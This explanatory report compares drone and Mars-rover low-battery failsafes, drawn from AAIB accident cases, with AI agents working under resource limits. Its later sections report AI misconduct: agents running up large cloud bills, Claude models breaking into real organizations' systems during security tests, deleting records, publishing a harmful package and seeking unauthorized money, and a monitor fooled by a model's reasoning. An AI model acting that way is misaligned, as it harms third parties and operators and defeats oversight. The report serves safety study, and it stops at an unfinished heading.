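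The forced landing is stricter. *DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom* (2023), a report by the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), cites the manual for a later model, which says the drone lands when it has only enough charge to descend from its current altitude. For the example drone, that would be at about 4 percent. The pilot can't cancel the landing but should still be able to steer around hazards on the way down.

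The model also has preset alerts, which on the drone in that report were at 30 and 20 percent. It lands ten seconds after the second alert, and immediately if the battery falls below 6 percent. A DJI pilot can therefore override the return home but not the landing. An ArduPilot user can override either by changing modes. The first stage then won't trigger again during that flight, so a drone without a second stage has no further battery protection.

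### Reserves in law

Aviation law requires crewed aircraft to carry a fixed fuel reserve. In the United States, an airplane pilot flying under visual flight rules must carry enough fuel to reach the first planned landing place and then fly for another 30 minutes by day or 45 by night. For helicopters, the reserve is 20 minutes.

Such a reserve would ground most multirotors, since many can't fly for 30 minutes in total. US rules for small drones (Part 107) instead require the pilot to check before takeoff that the drone has enough power for the planned flight. European Union product rules require most classes of drone above the lightest to warn the pilot of a low battery early enough for a safe landing. Neither set of rules specifies a number of minutes. A smaller reserve is reasonable for a multirotor because it can land in far more places than an airplane can, but the nearest place may be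 unsafe, such as a road or a crowd.

Part 107 normally requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, and operators need special permission to fly farther. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules, Part 108. Badgi (2026) expects, in *Beyond Line of Sight*, that they could make such flights routine. *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Congress set a deadline of December 7, 2026, and that the final text had spent 143 days in White House review by the end of November. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under federal review on December 3.

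### A warning set two volts lower

With no fixed legal reserve, the operator decides how much battery margin to keep. AAIB's *Freefly Systems Inc. Alta X* (2023) describes a 28 kg camera drone that filmed rowing races at Henley-on-Thames in June 2022. The manufacturer recommended taking off with more than 48 V and landing at 44 V. The pilot had lowered the low-battery warning from 44 V to 42 V based on experience, and was willing to take off below 48 V for short flights.

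The pilot planned to change the batteries after every third flight, but the accident happened on the sixth. The warning sounded when the drone was about 250 meters up the river. The pilot turned back at once, but the drone stopped responding when it was almost over its landing platform and fell 50 meters onto a boat with six people aboard. One of its batteries came to rest between two passengers. Nobody was hurt, but the AAIB estimated the impact energy at 13,700 joules. It cites Australian research which found that a blow to the head of more than 120 joules causes severe injury.

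The pilot's experience had some support, since the manufacturer knew of operators who had flown the drone without a payload for about 15 minutes after it reached 44 V. But a heavy drone draws more current, so it has much less flying time left at the same voltage. At 42 V, this one had too little even for a short flight back.

In its risk assessment, the operator had described a loss of battery power as potentially catastrophic, then reduced the risk rating to "low" because the crew would monitor the voltage. The pilot couldn't remember checking it before takeoff, and nobody had told the other two crew members what voltage was acceptable. The pilot also mentioned being tired and not wanting to miss races for the client. The AAIB thought the drone might have landed safely with the original warning level.

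### Batteries that reported too much charge

At Henley the voltage reading was available, but the crew didn't act on it in time. AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019) describes a failure that the pilot had much less chance of catching. An emergency service was flying the drone at Tilbury Docks in September 2018 with new batteries. They showed 100 percent charge at the start, but their voltage was 22.5 V instead of the 26.3 V normal for a full charge.

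The voltage had fallen to about 18 V six and a half minutes into the flight, while the display still showed 77 percent charge. The drone detected the low voltage and began an automatic landing three seconds later. The pilot saw a battery error and pressed the home button, with no apparent effect. Within seconds the motors stopped and the drone fell 20 meters onto a road that the crew had closed off.

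The batteries measured their charge by adding up the current that flowed in and out. In storage, some also registered a tiny "ghost" current that didn't exist, so the count crept upward over months. When somebody later charged such a battery, charging stopped when the count reached 100 percent, before the battery was full. The battery's software could correct for this, but the correction was off by default. DJI knowingly left it off because it expected the ghost current to be too small to matter.

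The return-to-home threshold depended on the false battery percentage, so it never triggered. The drone also checked voltage, but the AAIB concluded that the voltage threshold was too low to leave enough power for a landing. Three other Matrice 210s crashed in the UK that year with the same fault. One, near Keith in Scotland, lost power at 25 meters, 17 seconds after its automatic landing began. Another lost power less than two and a half seconds after its automatic landing began. The third, at Ledbury, fell from 4 meters while its display showed 75 percent charge.

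The repair took several attempts. The Tilbury batteries already had an update meant to turn the correction on, but it didn't take effect on some batteries. In November 2018, DJI issued another update and had the aircraft estimate the charge itself. If the aircraft's estimate differed from the battery's by more than 10 percentage points at a trigger point, the drone would return or land. heliguy's *DJI has 'successfully addressed' TB50 and TB55 battery issue* reports that these cautious first measures caused a small number of unnecessary returns and landings, and that DJI improved the estimate in December to prevent them.

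### Too much wind to fly home

AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) describes a police drone that blew away over Poole in November 2020. The forecast wind was about 11 meters per second (m/s), just under the manufacturer's limit of 12 m/s. The drone took off with two batteries and flew downwind toward a target 500 meters away.

| Time after takeoff | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:24 | Battery 1 disconnects. Its display freezes at 97 percent, while the combined charge, which the pilot can't see, drops from 97 to 48 |
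| 0:48 | The drone estimates the wind at 10 m/s and advises flying "with caution" |
| 1:11 | The estimate reaches 12 m/s, and the same message appears |
| 6:37 | At 552 meters, the wind is about 15 m/s and the drone drifts away at 3 m/s |
| 7:00 | Return-to-home starts at 633 meters, but the drone gets no closer |
| 8:28 | The controller loses contact at 806 meters |
| 10:05 | Battery 2 is at 23 percent, and an automatic landing starts |
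| 11:17 | The descent ends after the drone hits the wall of a house |

The drone came to rest on an unoccupied first-floor balcony. Battery 2 still had 16 percent charge, but the drone couldn't fly fast enough to get home. A multirotor has to tilt to fly forward, and when the combined charge dropped, the software reduced the maximum tilt from the usual 25 degrees to about 15. The limit was there for safety, but it wasn't in the user manual or on DJI's website. The pilot tried the faster "sport" mode, which canceled the return and had the same tilt limit.

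The drone would probably have got back without that limit, since its normal top speed was 16 to 17 m/s. Instead, the return-to-home ran for three minutes without bringing the drone any closer. A check on whether the distance was shrinking would have detected this within seconds. The drone could then have landed nearer the pilot and while still in radio contact, though it was over a town and might have had no safe place to land.

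DJI said that a message at 24 seconds told the pilot to land as soon as possible. The pilot remembered only a "battery communication error". Messages made no sound and disappeared from the screen after a few seconds, while the pilot was supposed to be watching the drone. CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting program, reprinted much of the investigation in *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* and asked whether manufacturers explain their control logic well enough for pilots to use it.

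### When the automatic action does the harm

A failsafe can cause an accident by landing a healthy drone. At a building site in Garstang in December 2022, the battery reading on a Mavic 2 Enterprise was 95 percent during control checks, then quickly dropped to 88. The pilot judged this enough for the job and continued. The drone later reported a critically low battery, without first giving a warning at 30 percent, and began a landing that the pilot couldn't cancel.

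The pilot tried to steer the drone to a clear area, but it flew erratically and stopped responding. It hit a worker on the arm, causing no injury, and fell into cement. Afterward the battery's indicator showed between 50 and 75 percent, and a repair shop found nothing wrong with the drone. The AAIB couldn't explain the reading or the loss of control. If the battery was more than half full, the landing was unnecessary. But the drone might have hit someone anyway, because the pilot could no longer control it.

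A crash in Jersey in December 2017 has a clearer cause. The display on a Matrice 210 showed 12 minutes of flight left when a low-voltage warning appeared and all four motors stopped. A second later the warning vanished and the motors restarted, too late to prevent the crash. According to the AAIB's Tilbury report, DJI knew of a software fault that wrongly registered the battery level as too low and cut the power. A shutdown can protect a battery from damage, but it is safe only when the drone is on the ground.

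The safety of an automatic landing also depends on what is below the drone. A user-submitted entry in the ASN database, citing an AAIB record, describes a 2021 flight over the sea off Shetland. The battery showed 96 percent at the start and "critically low" 75 seconds later, and the drone landed itself in the water. It is unclear from the entry whether the battery was really empty, and so whether the pilot could have reached the shore. In Brixton, London, in 2018, strong wind pushed a different make of drone off its position. A software error then made it land away from its home point, and it hit a tree.

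### How many accidents involve power loss

The AAIB's Tilbury report mentions 12 accidents in which a Matrice 210 fell after a technical failure. At least five of them (42 percent) involved the battery system, counting the four false readings and the Jersey shutdown. That share covers only falls of one model, during a period when it had a known battery fault.

The AAIB's brief records of less serious events give a different picture. It published two for December 2025 and January 2026 and six for April and May 2026, including two about model aircraft. Only one of the eight mentions a low battery, and that drone hit a power line while still flying. In another, the motors shut down for unknown reasons. Power loss accounts for at most one of the eight, and the sample is far too small to give a general rate.

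The answer also depends on what counts as power loss. Unmanned Airspace's *UK’s AAIB publishes reports on UAS accidents* calls power failure "a common cause" in a headline, based on two reports. One covers the Henley accident. The other covers an accident in which heat damage separated the connectors between the battery and the drone, which no low-battery rule could have prevented. The Poole accident could count as a battery fault, a wind accident or a landing accident.

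Most drone accidents probably never reach the AAIB. A hobbyist who loses a drone in an empty field has little reason to report it, whereas police forces and companies have procedures for doing so. The short records rely mainly on the pilot's own account, and the AAIB warns that it can't vouch for their accuracy. Pilots may prefer to blame the battery rather than their own decisions, and the evidence is sometimes lost, as when the Henley drone's flight logs ended up at the bottom of a river. Manufacturers hold much of the remaining data. In the Poole investigation, DJI had not answered all of the AAIB's follow-up questions after five months.

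As with safe mode, nobody counts the flights that a failsafe saved. DJI told the AAIB in 2021 that people make tens of millions of drone flights a year worldwide.

### Whether the pilot should be able to refuse

The argument for letting the pilot cancel a forced landing is that the software may lack information about what is below the drone or whether the battery reading is correct. The Shetland drone landed in the sea because its rules did not account for water. If ditching is certain to destroy the drone, its owner loses nothing more by trying to reach the shore, provided that nobody is underneath. The argument is stronger when the alarm is false, because the pilot can cancel the landing and fly home.

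A hobbyist in *normal battery failsafe threshold* goes further and leaves the failsafe off, preferring to risk the battery rather than the whole aircraft. That is reasonable when an early landing would wreck the drone and flying on would only wear out the battery. But this reasoning doesn't account for the people below, who bear part of the risk and have no say in it.

The case against letting pilots override a low-battery landing is that staying in the air doesn't add any energy. If the pilot is wrong about the battery, the drone falls instead of descending under control, and pilots are often under pressure to continue. The Henley pilot, who had a client's races to film, didn't override a landing, but lowering the warning level had a similar effect. In December 2025 a pilot in Willington, searching for a missing person at night, canceled an automatic return for low battery and, while flying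 manually, hit a power line that nobody had seen. The search may have been worth the risk. The short record doesn't include the remaining charge or the pilot's reason for canceling.

Pilots also have trouble telling a true alarm from a false one. At Tilbury the battery percentage was wrong and the low-voltage alarm was right, so a pilot who trusted the 77 percent reading and canceled the landing would have made things worse. At Garstang the alarm may have been false. Both pilots had seconds to decide and no independent measurement to check the alarm against.

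DJI lets the pilot steer during an automatic landing but not cancel it. This helps the pilot avoid a bad landing spot, but not a landing triggered by a false alarm. The rule could let the pilot fly farther before landing. If the example drone is 60 meters up and descends at 3 m/s, it needs 20 seconds to land. At 5 percent charge it has 45 seconds, so it could fly sideways for up to 25 seconds, covering as much as 250 meters in still air, before it has to descend. A good rule would let the pilot choose a landing place within that distance, less a margin for wind and gauge error, and then land the drone even if the pilot tried to cancel.

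A second estimate of the charge is more useful against false alarms than an override button, because it can resolve the disagreement before the drone is in trouble. The drone still needs a rule for what to do when the estimates differ. DJI chose to have it land or return, which is the safer error over an open field but not over water.

The case for letting the pilot override the return-to-home stage is strong, as long as the landing stage stays active. Return-to-home starts earlier, when the pilot usually still has enough charge to correct a mistake, and flying straight home can be dangerous or, as at Poole, impossible. The case is weaker when the pilot can't see the drone or what lies beneath it, which would be normal on the long flights that Part 108 is meant to allow.

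## Experiments and incidents: AI agents given limited resources

A drone's forced landing doesn't depend on the software that chose the route. Many AI agents have no equivalent safeguard. Their budget may be only a line in their instructions, in which case staying within it depends on the model.

An agent may exceed its budget because it lacks the competence to estimate how much its work will use, or because it estimates correctly but is willing to carry on anyway. In either case, it can keep exceeding the budget only if the surrounding system (the software, accounts and permissions that people set up) doesn't stop it. Most of the experiments and incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide good evidence about only one of these three factors: competence, willingness or the surrounding system.

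### Forecasting the cost of a task

Rover teams forecast the battery's charge before they approve a plan. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can forecast their own spending. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 Instant from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. The agents solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions by searching documents, repaired real software, and ran a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks with limits on cost, time and storage space.

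Each agent first worked without a budget while the researchers recorded the resources each step used. The researchers then showed the same model the record up to a given step and asked how much more it would need to finish. The answer could be a range or a statement that the agent could no longer succeed within the budget, which was 2,500 tokens for a puzzle.

Most of the ranges did not contain the actual resource use. In successful runs, they contained it 50 percent of the time at best (Gemini in the warehouse) and never at worst (Qwen on searches). On software repairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate, at 44 percent. Opus 4.7 completed the most repairs, but only 30 percent of its ranges were correct. For every model on every task, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high.

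The warnings also came late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A drone that forecast its battery this way would often give a warning only after it no longer had enough charge to return.

Even late warnings could save some resources. Lin and colleagues used the records to calculate what would have happened if software had ended each run as soon as the model reported that success was impossible.

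| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms per question in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, less than the false-alarm rates suggest. If the researchers asked nine times in a run and the errors were independent, Sonnet's 3.3 percent false-alarm rate would end about a quarter of successful runs, so the false alarms must have clustered in a few successful runs. The researchers asked after the work rather than during it because each question uses tokens, and the savings don't include those tokens.

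On the puzzles, training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on the yes-or-no question from 26 percent to about 90 percent. Even with further training, its predicted ranges contained the actual amount used only 47 percent of the time. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on another, so a developer can't assume that an agent that forecasts well on one kind of task will forecast well on another.

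This experiment measures competence. The agents had no budget while they worked, so the results don't show whether they would have economized near a limit or stopped when they reached it.

### Showing the agent what is left

Agents can also use too little of their budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents a fixed number of searches and page visits per question, and software ended the run when either ran out. When the researchers raised a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent's allowance from 10 of each to 100, its average number of searches rose only from 8 to 14. It often stopped with most of its allowance unused, either because it judged its answer sufficient or because it was stuck.

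The researchers then added a "Budget Tracker", which showed the agent after every tool call how many calls it had used and how many remained. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for all three models on all three sets of search questions, though some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The tracker also began with brief advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the count may not explain the whole gain.

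The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find.

| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

The agent with the tracker and 10 calls matched the accuracy of the agent with 100 calls and cost 31 percent less. But it cost 31 percent more than the agent with 10 calls and no tracker, so the tracker helped the agent get more out of its allowance without making it spend less.

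This experiment also measures competence, since the software prevented agents from exceeding their budget. It doesn't show how often agents finish with usable work before the budget runs out, because the accuracy scores treat an agent that ran out of calls before answering the same as one that answered incorrectly.

Developers can also put the planning outside the model. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a layer that predicts whether the next tool calls will serve the agent's purpose and enforces the budget without retraining the model. The layer does part of the job of staying within budget, much as a barrier-function filter does on a drone.

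### A robot that could not dock

Language models have also planned work for robots with batteries. In *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026), a plan for building a wall ran short of charge around steps nine to eleven, and one charging stop was enough to fix it. Google's Gemma 3 put the stop early, while Meta's Llama 4 put it so late that the robot would reach the charger with 0 percent charge. That plan left no reserve, but it passed because the check only ruled out a charge below zero.

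In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs put models in charge of a real robot, a small wheeled one with a camera, a laser scanner and a charging dock. The model chose actions such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photo, sending a message or docking, and the robot's own software controlled the motors. The main task was to fetch butter, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes. Five shorter tasks tested parts of this, such as working out which package held the butter.

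Each model attempted each task five times. The models were compared with three people who controlled the robot through a web page and did not know the building.

| Controller | Average completion rate |
|---|---|
| People | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 (trained for robots) | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% |

The top three models completed 12, 11 and 9 of their 30 attempts, so their order means little. Every attempt started with enough charge, so the scores measure how well the models found their way and dealt with people, not how well they managed a battery.

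The low-battery episode happened earlier, while the team was still developing the test. The battery was running down, the dock malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had instructions to redock. It responded sensibly at first, checking the dock and trying to dock. It got a timeout error and found the battery at 19 percent and not charging. It reported this and suggested that a person might need to step in. After a second failure it gave similar advice, including checking the dock's power, but it kept receiving the same instruction to redock.

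By the twenty-first round, the model was writing mock error messages, and it later wrote a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. In one reply, it announced that the system had become conscious. These replies repeated the exact battery percentage, voltage and current from the second attempt, so the model was probably copying old readings instead of taking new ones. The text is full of parody and is poor evidence of distress or of any plan to disobey. The published transcript doesn't show the robot doing anything dangerous.

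The model's first reply included a request for a person's help, but the surrounding system kept the loop running for more than 20 further rounds. A limit on repeated attempts would have ended it. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

The episode prompted the researchers to test whether a model would share confidential information in exchange for a working charger. They let the battery run low, made it appear that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it if the model shared a picture of a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, but it may not have recognized the document as confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but gave the laptop's location. The researchers don't report making the same requests with a full battery, so we can't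 tell whether the low charge made a difference.

Newer models control robots better. On Anthropic's robot-control tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389, compared with 0.115 for the older Opus 4. The tests include walking a four-legged robot through a maze and moving a plate, so the results tell us more about how models control movement than about how they handle a low battery.

### Keeping a quantity near its target

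A battery can be too full as well as too empty, and Perseverance sometimes has to waste energy to avoid overcharging. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can maintain homeostasis, which means holding a quantity near a target, as an animal does with its body temperature.

The tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model saw the current level and chose how much to consume. Consuming raised the level, and random changes moved it up or down by a few units. The model also received a score, which fell as the level moved further from its target of 100.

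Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage, but when they had two independent quantities, they often let one keep rising past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was already 300 units over the target when it consumed 15 more, then 20, 25 and 30. By step 99 it was consuming 325 at a time, and it finished almost 11,000 units over. In another trial, it kept both quantities close to target for 41 steps, then began to overshoot on one and finished 227 units over.

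Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe failures as rare with one quantity and frequent with two, but they give no overall failure rates. They published the raw data along with selected examples. The examples show clearly what the failure looks like, but not how often an agent would fail at similar work.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, also reports that a model that starts to behave this way usually doesn't recover. This is partly because the task let the model raise a quantity but not lower it, so after a large overshoot it could only stop consuming and wait. Waiting would still have stopped the quantity from climbing. One explanation the paper offers is that the model continues the pattern of its own recent actions, so 15, 20, 25 is followed by 30 whatever the current level is.

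A second task gave the model a fixed 10 units per step to divide between two stocks, and adding to the larger stock earned less and less. Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first stock, which ended at 1,076 units compared with 154 for the second. A reminder to balance the two made such failures less common but didn't eliminate them. The cap limited the damage because the gap could grow by only 10 units per step, whereas a single step could add 325 in the task without a cap.

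These tests mainly measure competence over long runs. The models often did the task correctly for dozens of steps before they failed, so they would have passed a short test. Nothing in the results suggests a motive for the overshoot. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Pihlakas and colleagues also point to similar results with money. In slot-machine experiments by Lee, Shin and colleagues, language models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own bets and targets. Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business, and every model had some runs that went wrong. These failures didn't coincide with the model's message history filling up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

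### AI-planned drives on Mars

Anthropic's Claude models planned the routes for Perseverance's drives on December 8 and 10, 2025, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The AI analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human drivers normally choose the waypoints, usually placing them no more than 100 meters apart.

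Before sending the drive commands to Mars, engineers then ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Perseverance drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second. It still compared possible paths for itself as it drove.

The second drive took two and a half hours, which would use 20 percentage points of the imaginary rover's charge. NASA's account includes no battery figures.

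NASA JPL says the engineering team did the checks but doesn't name anyone who approved the commands. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reports in its summary *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude* that JPL engineers reviewed them and made slight adjustments. If that is right, NASA's phrase "without the input of human route planners" describes the AI's draft better than the final commands.

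The drives show that a model was competent enough to draft two usable routes and that JPL had a system for checking them. They don't test willingness, because the model never controlled the rover. There is no comparison with human-planned drives over the same ground, and NASA doesn't report whether engineers rejected any earlier drafts.

### Agents that overspent

Many commercial agents can spend money without any such check. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator asked it in May 2026 to scan a hobbyists' computer network. The agent rented five large cloud servers from Amazon, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The agent had no spending limit and didn't need approval to rent the servers. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, though Amazon later reduced it to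 $1,894.

Spending can also rise too fast for people to react. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company's agent was correcting discrepancies in a ledger when it came across a corrupted entry that one of its tools couldn't process. The agent kept trying to fix the entry and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions.

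That is more than $830 a minute. If someone had read an alert and stopped the agent after 15 minutes, the company would already have spent about $12,500. A hard limit of $500 would have stopped the agent in about 36 seconds.

A limit also has to stay fixed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that the agent of Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, wasted $1,000 over a weekend. Jenkins found the loss "pretty annoying" but did not consider it large. Churchill (2026) explains in *The token wallet that refilled itself* that the agent's account charged another $1,000 to a credit card whenever its balance ran out, which limited the size of each payment but not the total.

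These cases are evidence about the systems around the models, but they don't show whether the models misjudged the cost or ignored it. They also can't show how common overspending is, because agents that stay within budget are rarely in the news. Most of the details come second-hand from small outlets.

### A boundary stated only in the prompt

An agent can exceed limits on access as well as money. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The model had to find information hidden on a target computer. The prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

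| Model | What happened | How the model described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Simulated at first, then real |
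| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic had disclosed the first three in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and had considered them closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the incidents with different evidence. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that the internet was real, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model had stopped on its own in the real incident but continued in most of the reruns.

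So the incidents involved the models' willingness as well as a faulty system. Anthropic describes the models as reckless in pursuing their tasks and biased in reading evidence, but found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts at concealment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the 30 percent rate may not predict what they would do on a real network.

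Mythos 5 also tried to obtain money that nobody had given it, to pay for a service it needed. A limit on its own account would not have prevented that, because the money would have come from elsewhere.

Some of the monitors had the same weakness as a drone's monitor that relies on a faulty battery gauge. Anthropic tested one kind that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behavior in tests. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, however, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

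The four incidents came from seven test runs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents, then searched 481 million and found no others as serious. Neither total gives a useful incident rate, because nobody knows how many of those runs had an open connection that the model had any reason to use. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

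The design of the exercise also helped cause the fourth incident. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no working way to stop. Perseverance, by contrast, can drop an activity it can't complete and go to sleep.

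## Comparison: which practices carry over to AI agents

Developers could directly copy Perseverance's ability to abandon a task. Other rover and drone practices depend on conditions that may not hold for AI agents.

| Condition | Rovers and drones | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is one measurable quantity | Mostly, though the gauge can be wrong | True of spending, not of harm |
| Physics enforces the limit | Yes | No, software and people do |
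| Stopping is safe | For a parked rover, not for a flying drone | Often, but not partway through a task |
| The fault is not strategic | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The last protection is independent of the software it guards | In the best designs | Yes, if the agent can't reach it |
| People have time to respond | Often days for a rover, seconds for a drone | Sometimes only seconds |
| Engineers test one fixed design for years | Yes for Perseverance | No, developers replace models within months |

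### The case for borrowing

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise when software, people and organizations interact. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, Phoenix's software followed its programming, but it disconnected a healthy battery just as the lander ran short of energy. An AI model that often makes mistakes can still be safe to use if the system around it catches them in time.

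According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the system, and a model of how the system behaves. In many of the rover and drone failures, one of these was missing or faulty. Spirit's software couldn't act because its shutdown was stuck. The drone at Tilbury had a false battery reading, and NASA's test software used outdated capacity figures for its batteries. The same requirements apply to controlling an AI agent's budget. A monitor that only emails a warning has no way to act, and one that gets the bill a day late can't observe the spending in time.

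Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such gaps in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. If a command to stop an agent is missing, for example, the agent keeps spending money. If the command comes in the middle of a database update, it can leave the update half finished. If it comes late, the agent has already spent the money, and if the stop ends too soon, the agent restarts with the same fault.

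*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes of harm that less structured approaches may miss. Leading AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert forecasts but described no systematic method like it. Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. They judged that finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They made that judgment in hindsight, but the analysis cost little compared with a major incident.

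### A limit that somebody has to enforce

An agent's spending is easier to measure than a battery's charge, because providers count tokens and bill for them. But an agent uses several resources at once. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each resource its own cap, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5, and stops the agent when it reaches any of them. An agent that has used only 40 percent of its tokens is therefore close to being stopped if it has used 90 percent of its calls.

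A monitor also generally receives a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop one that is already using too many tokens. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

A rover shuts down when its battery is empty, whatever its software does, but an AI agent can keep running past its budget as long as someone keeps paying for it. Ye and Tan describe a group of agents in late 2025, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. At that average rate, a $100 cap would have stopped them in about 34 minutes.

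Models often exceed a tight budget even when the prompt states it, so Ye and Tan also use an external monitor that halts the agent at the limit. They tested this on 70 programming problems, which agents solved by writing, testing and revising code.

| | No limits stated, up to 6 rounds | 50,000-token budget, up to 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 42 | 37 |

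The difference in problems solved could be due to chance. On average, agents used so much less than the 50,000-token budget that it can rarely have stopped them. Most of the saving probably came from fewer rounds and regular reminders of how much was left. The experiment is therefore better evidence for limiting retries than for capping tokens.

### Stopping partway through

A paused agent uses almost nothing, but what it has started can continue without it, such as rented servers that keep adding to the bill. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. Each time it moves a meeting, it has to email everyone invited. If a spending limit stops it between those two steps, people will turn up at the old time.

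*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software that blocks dangerous actions, concludes that blocking them individually doesn't guarantee that the task as a whole ends safely. An agent therefore needs a reserve for reaching a safe state, as a drone does. The right size depends on what the agent must do before it can stop safely. An agent that has only read documents can stop at once, but one that has rented 20 servers has to save its results and shut the servers down first.

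Developers can keep this reserve small by dividing the work into steps that each leave everything in order. Curiosity's planners do this by ending each block of activities with a cleanup command.

### Keeping the last protection out of reach

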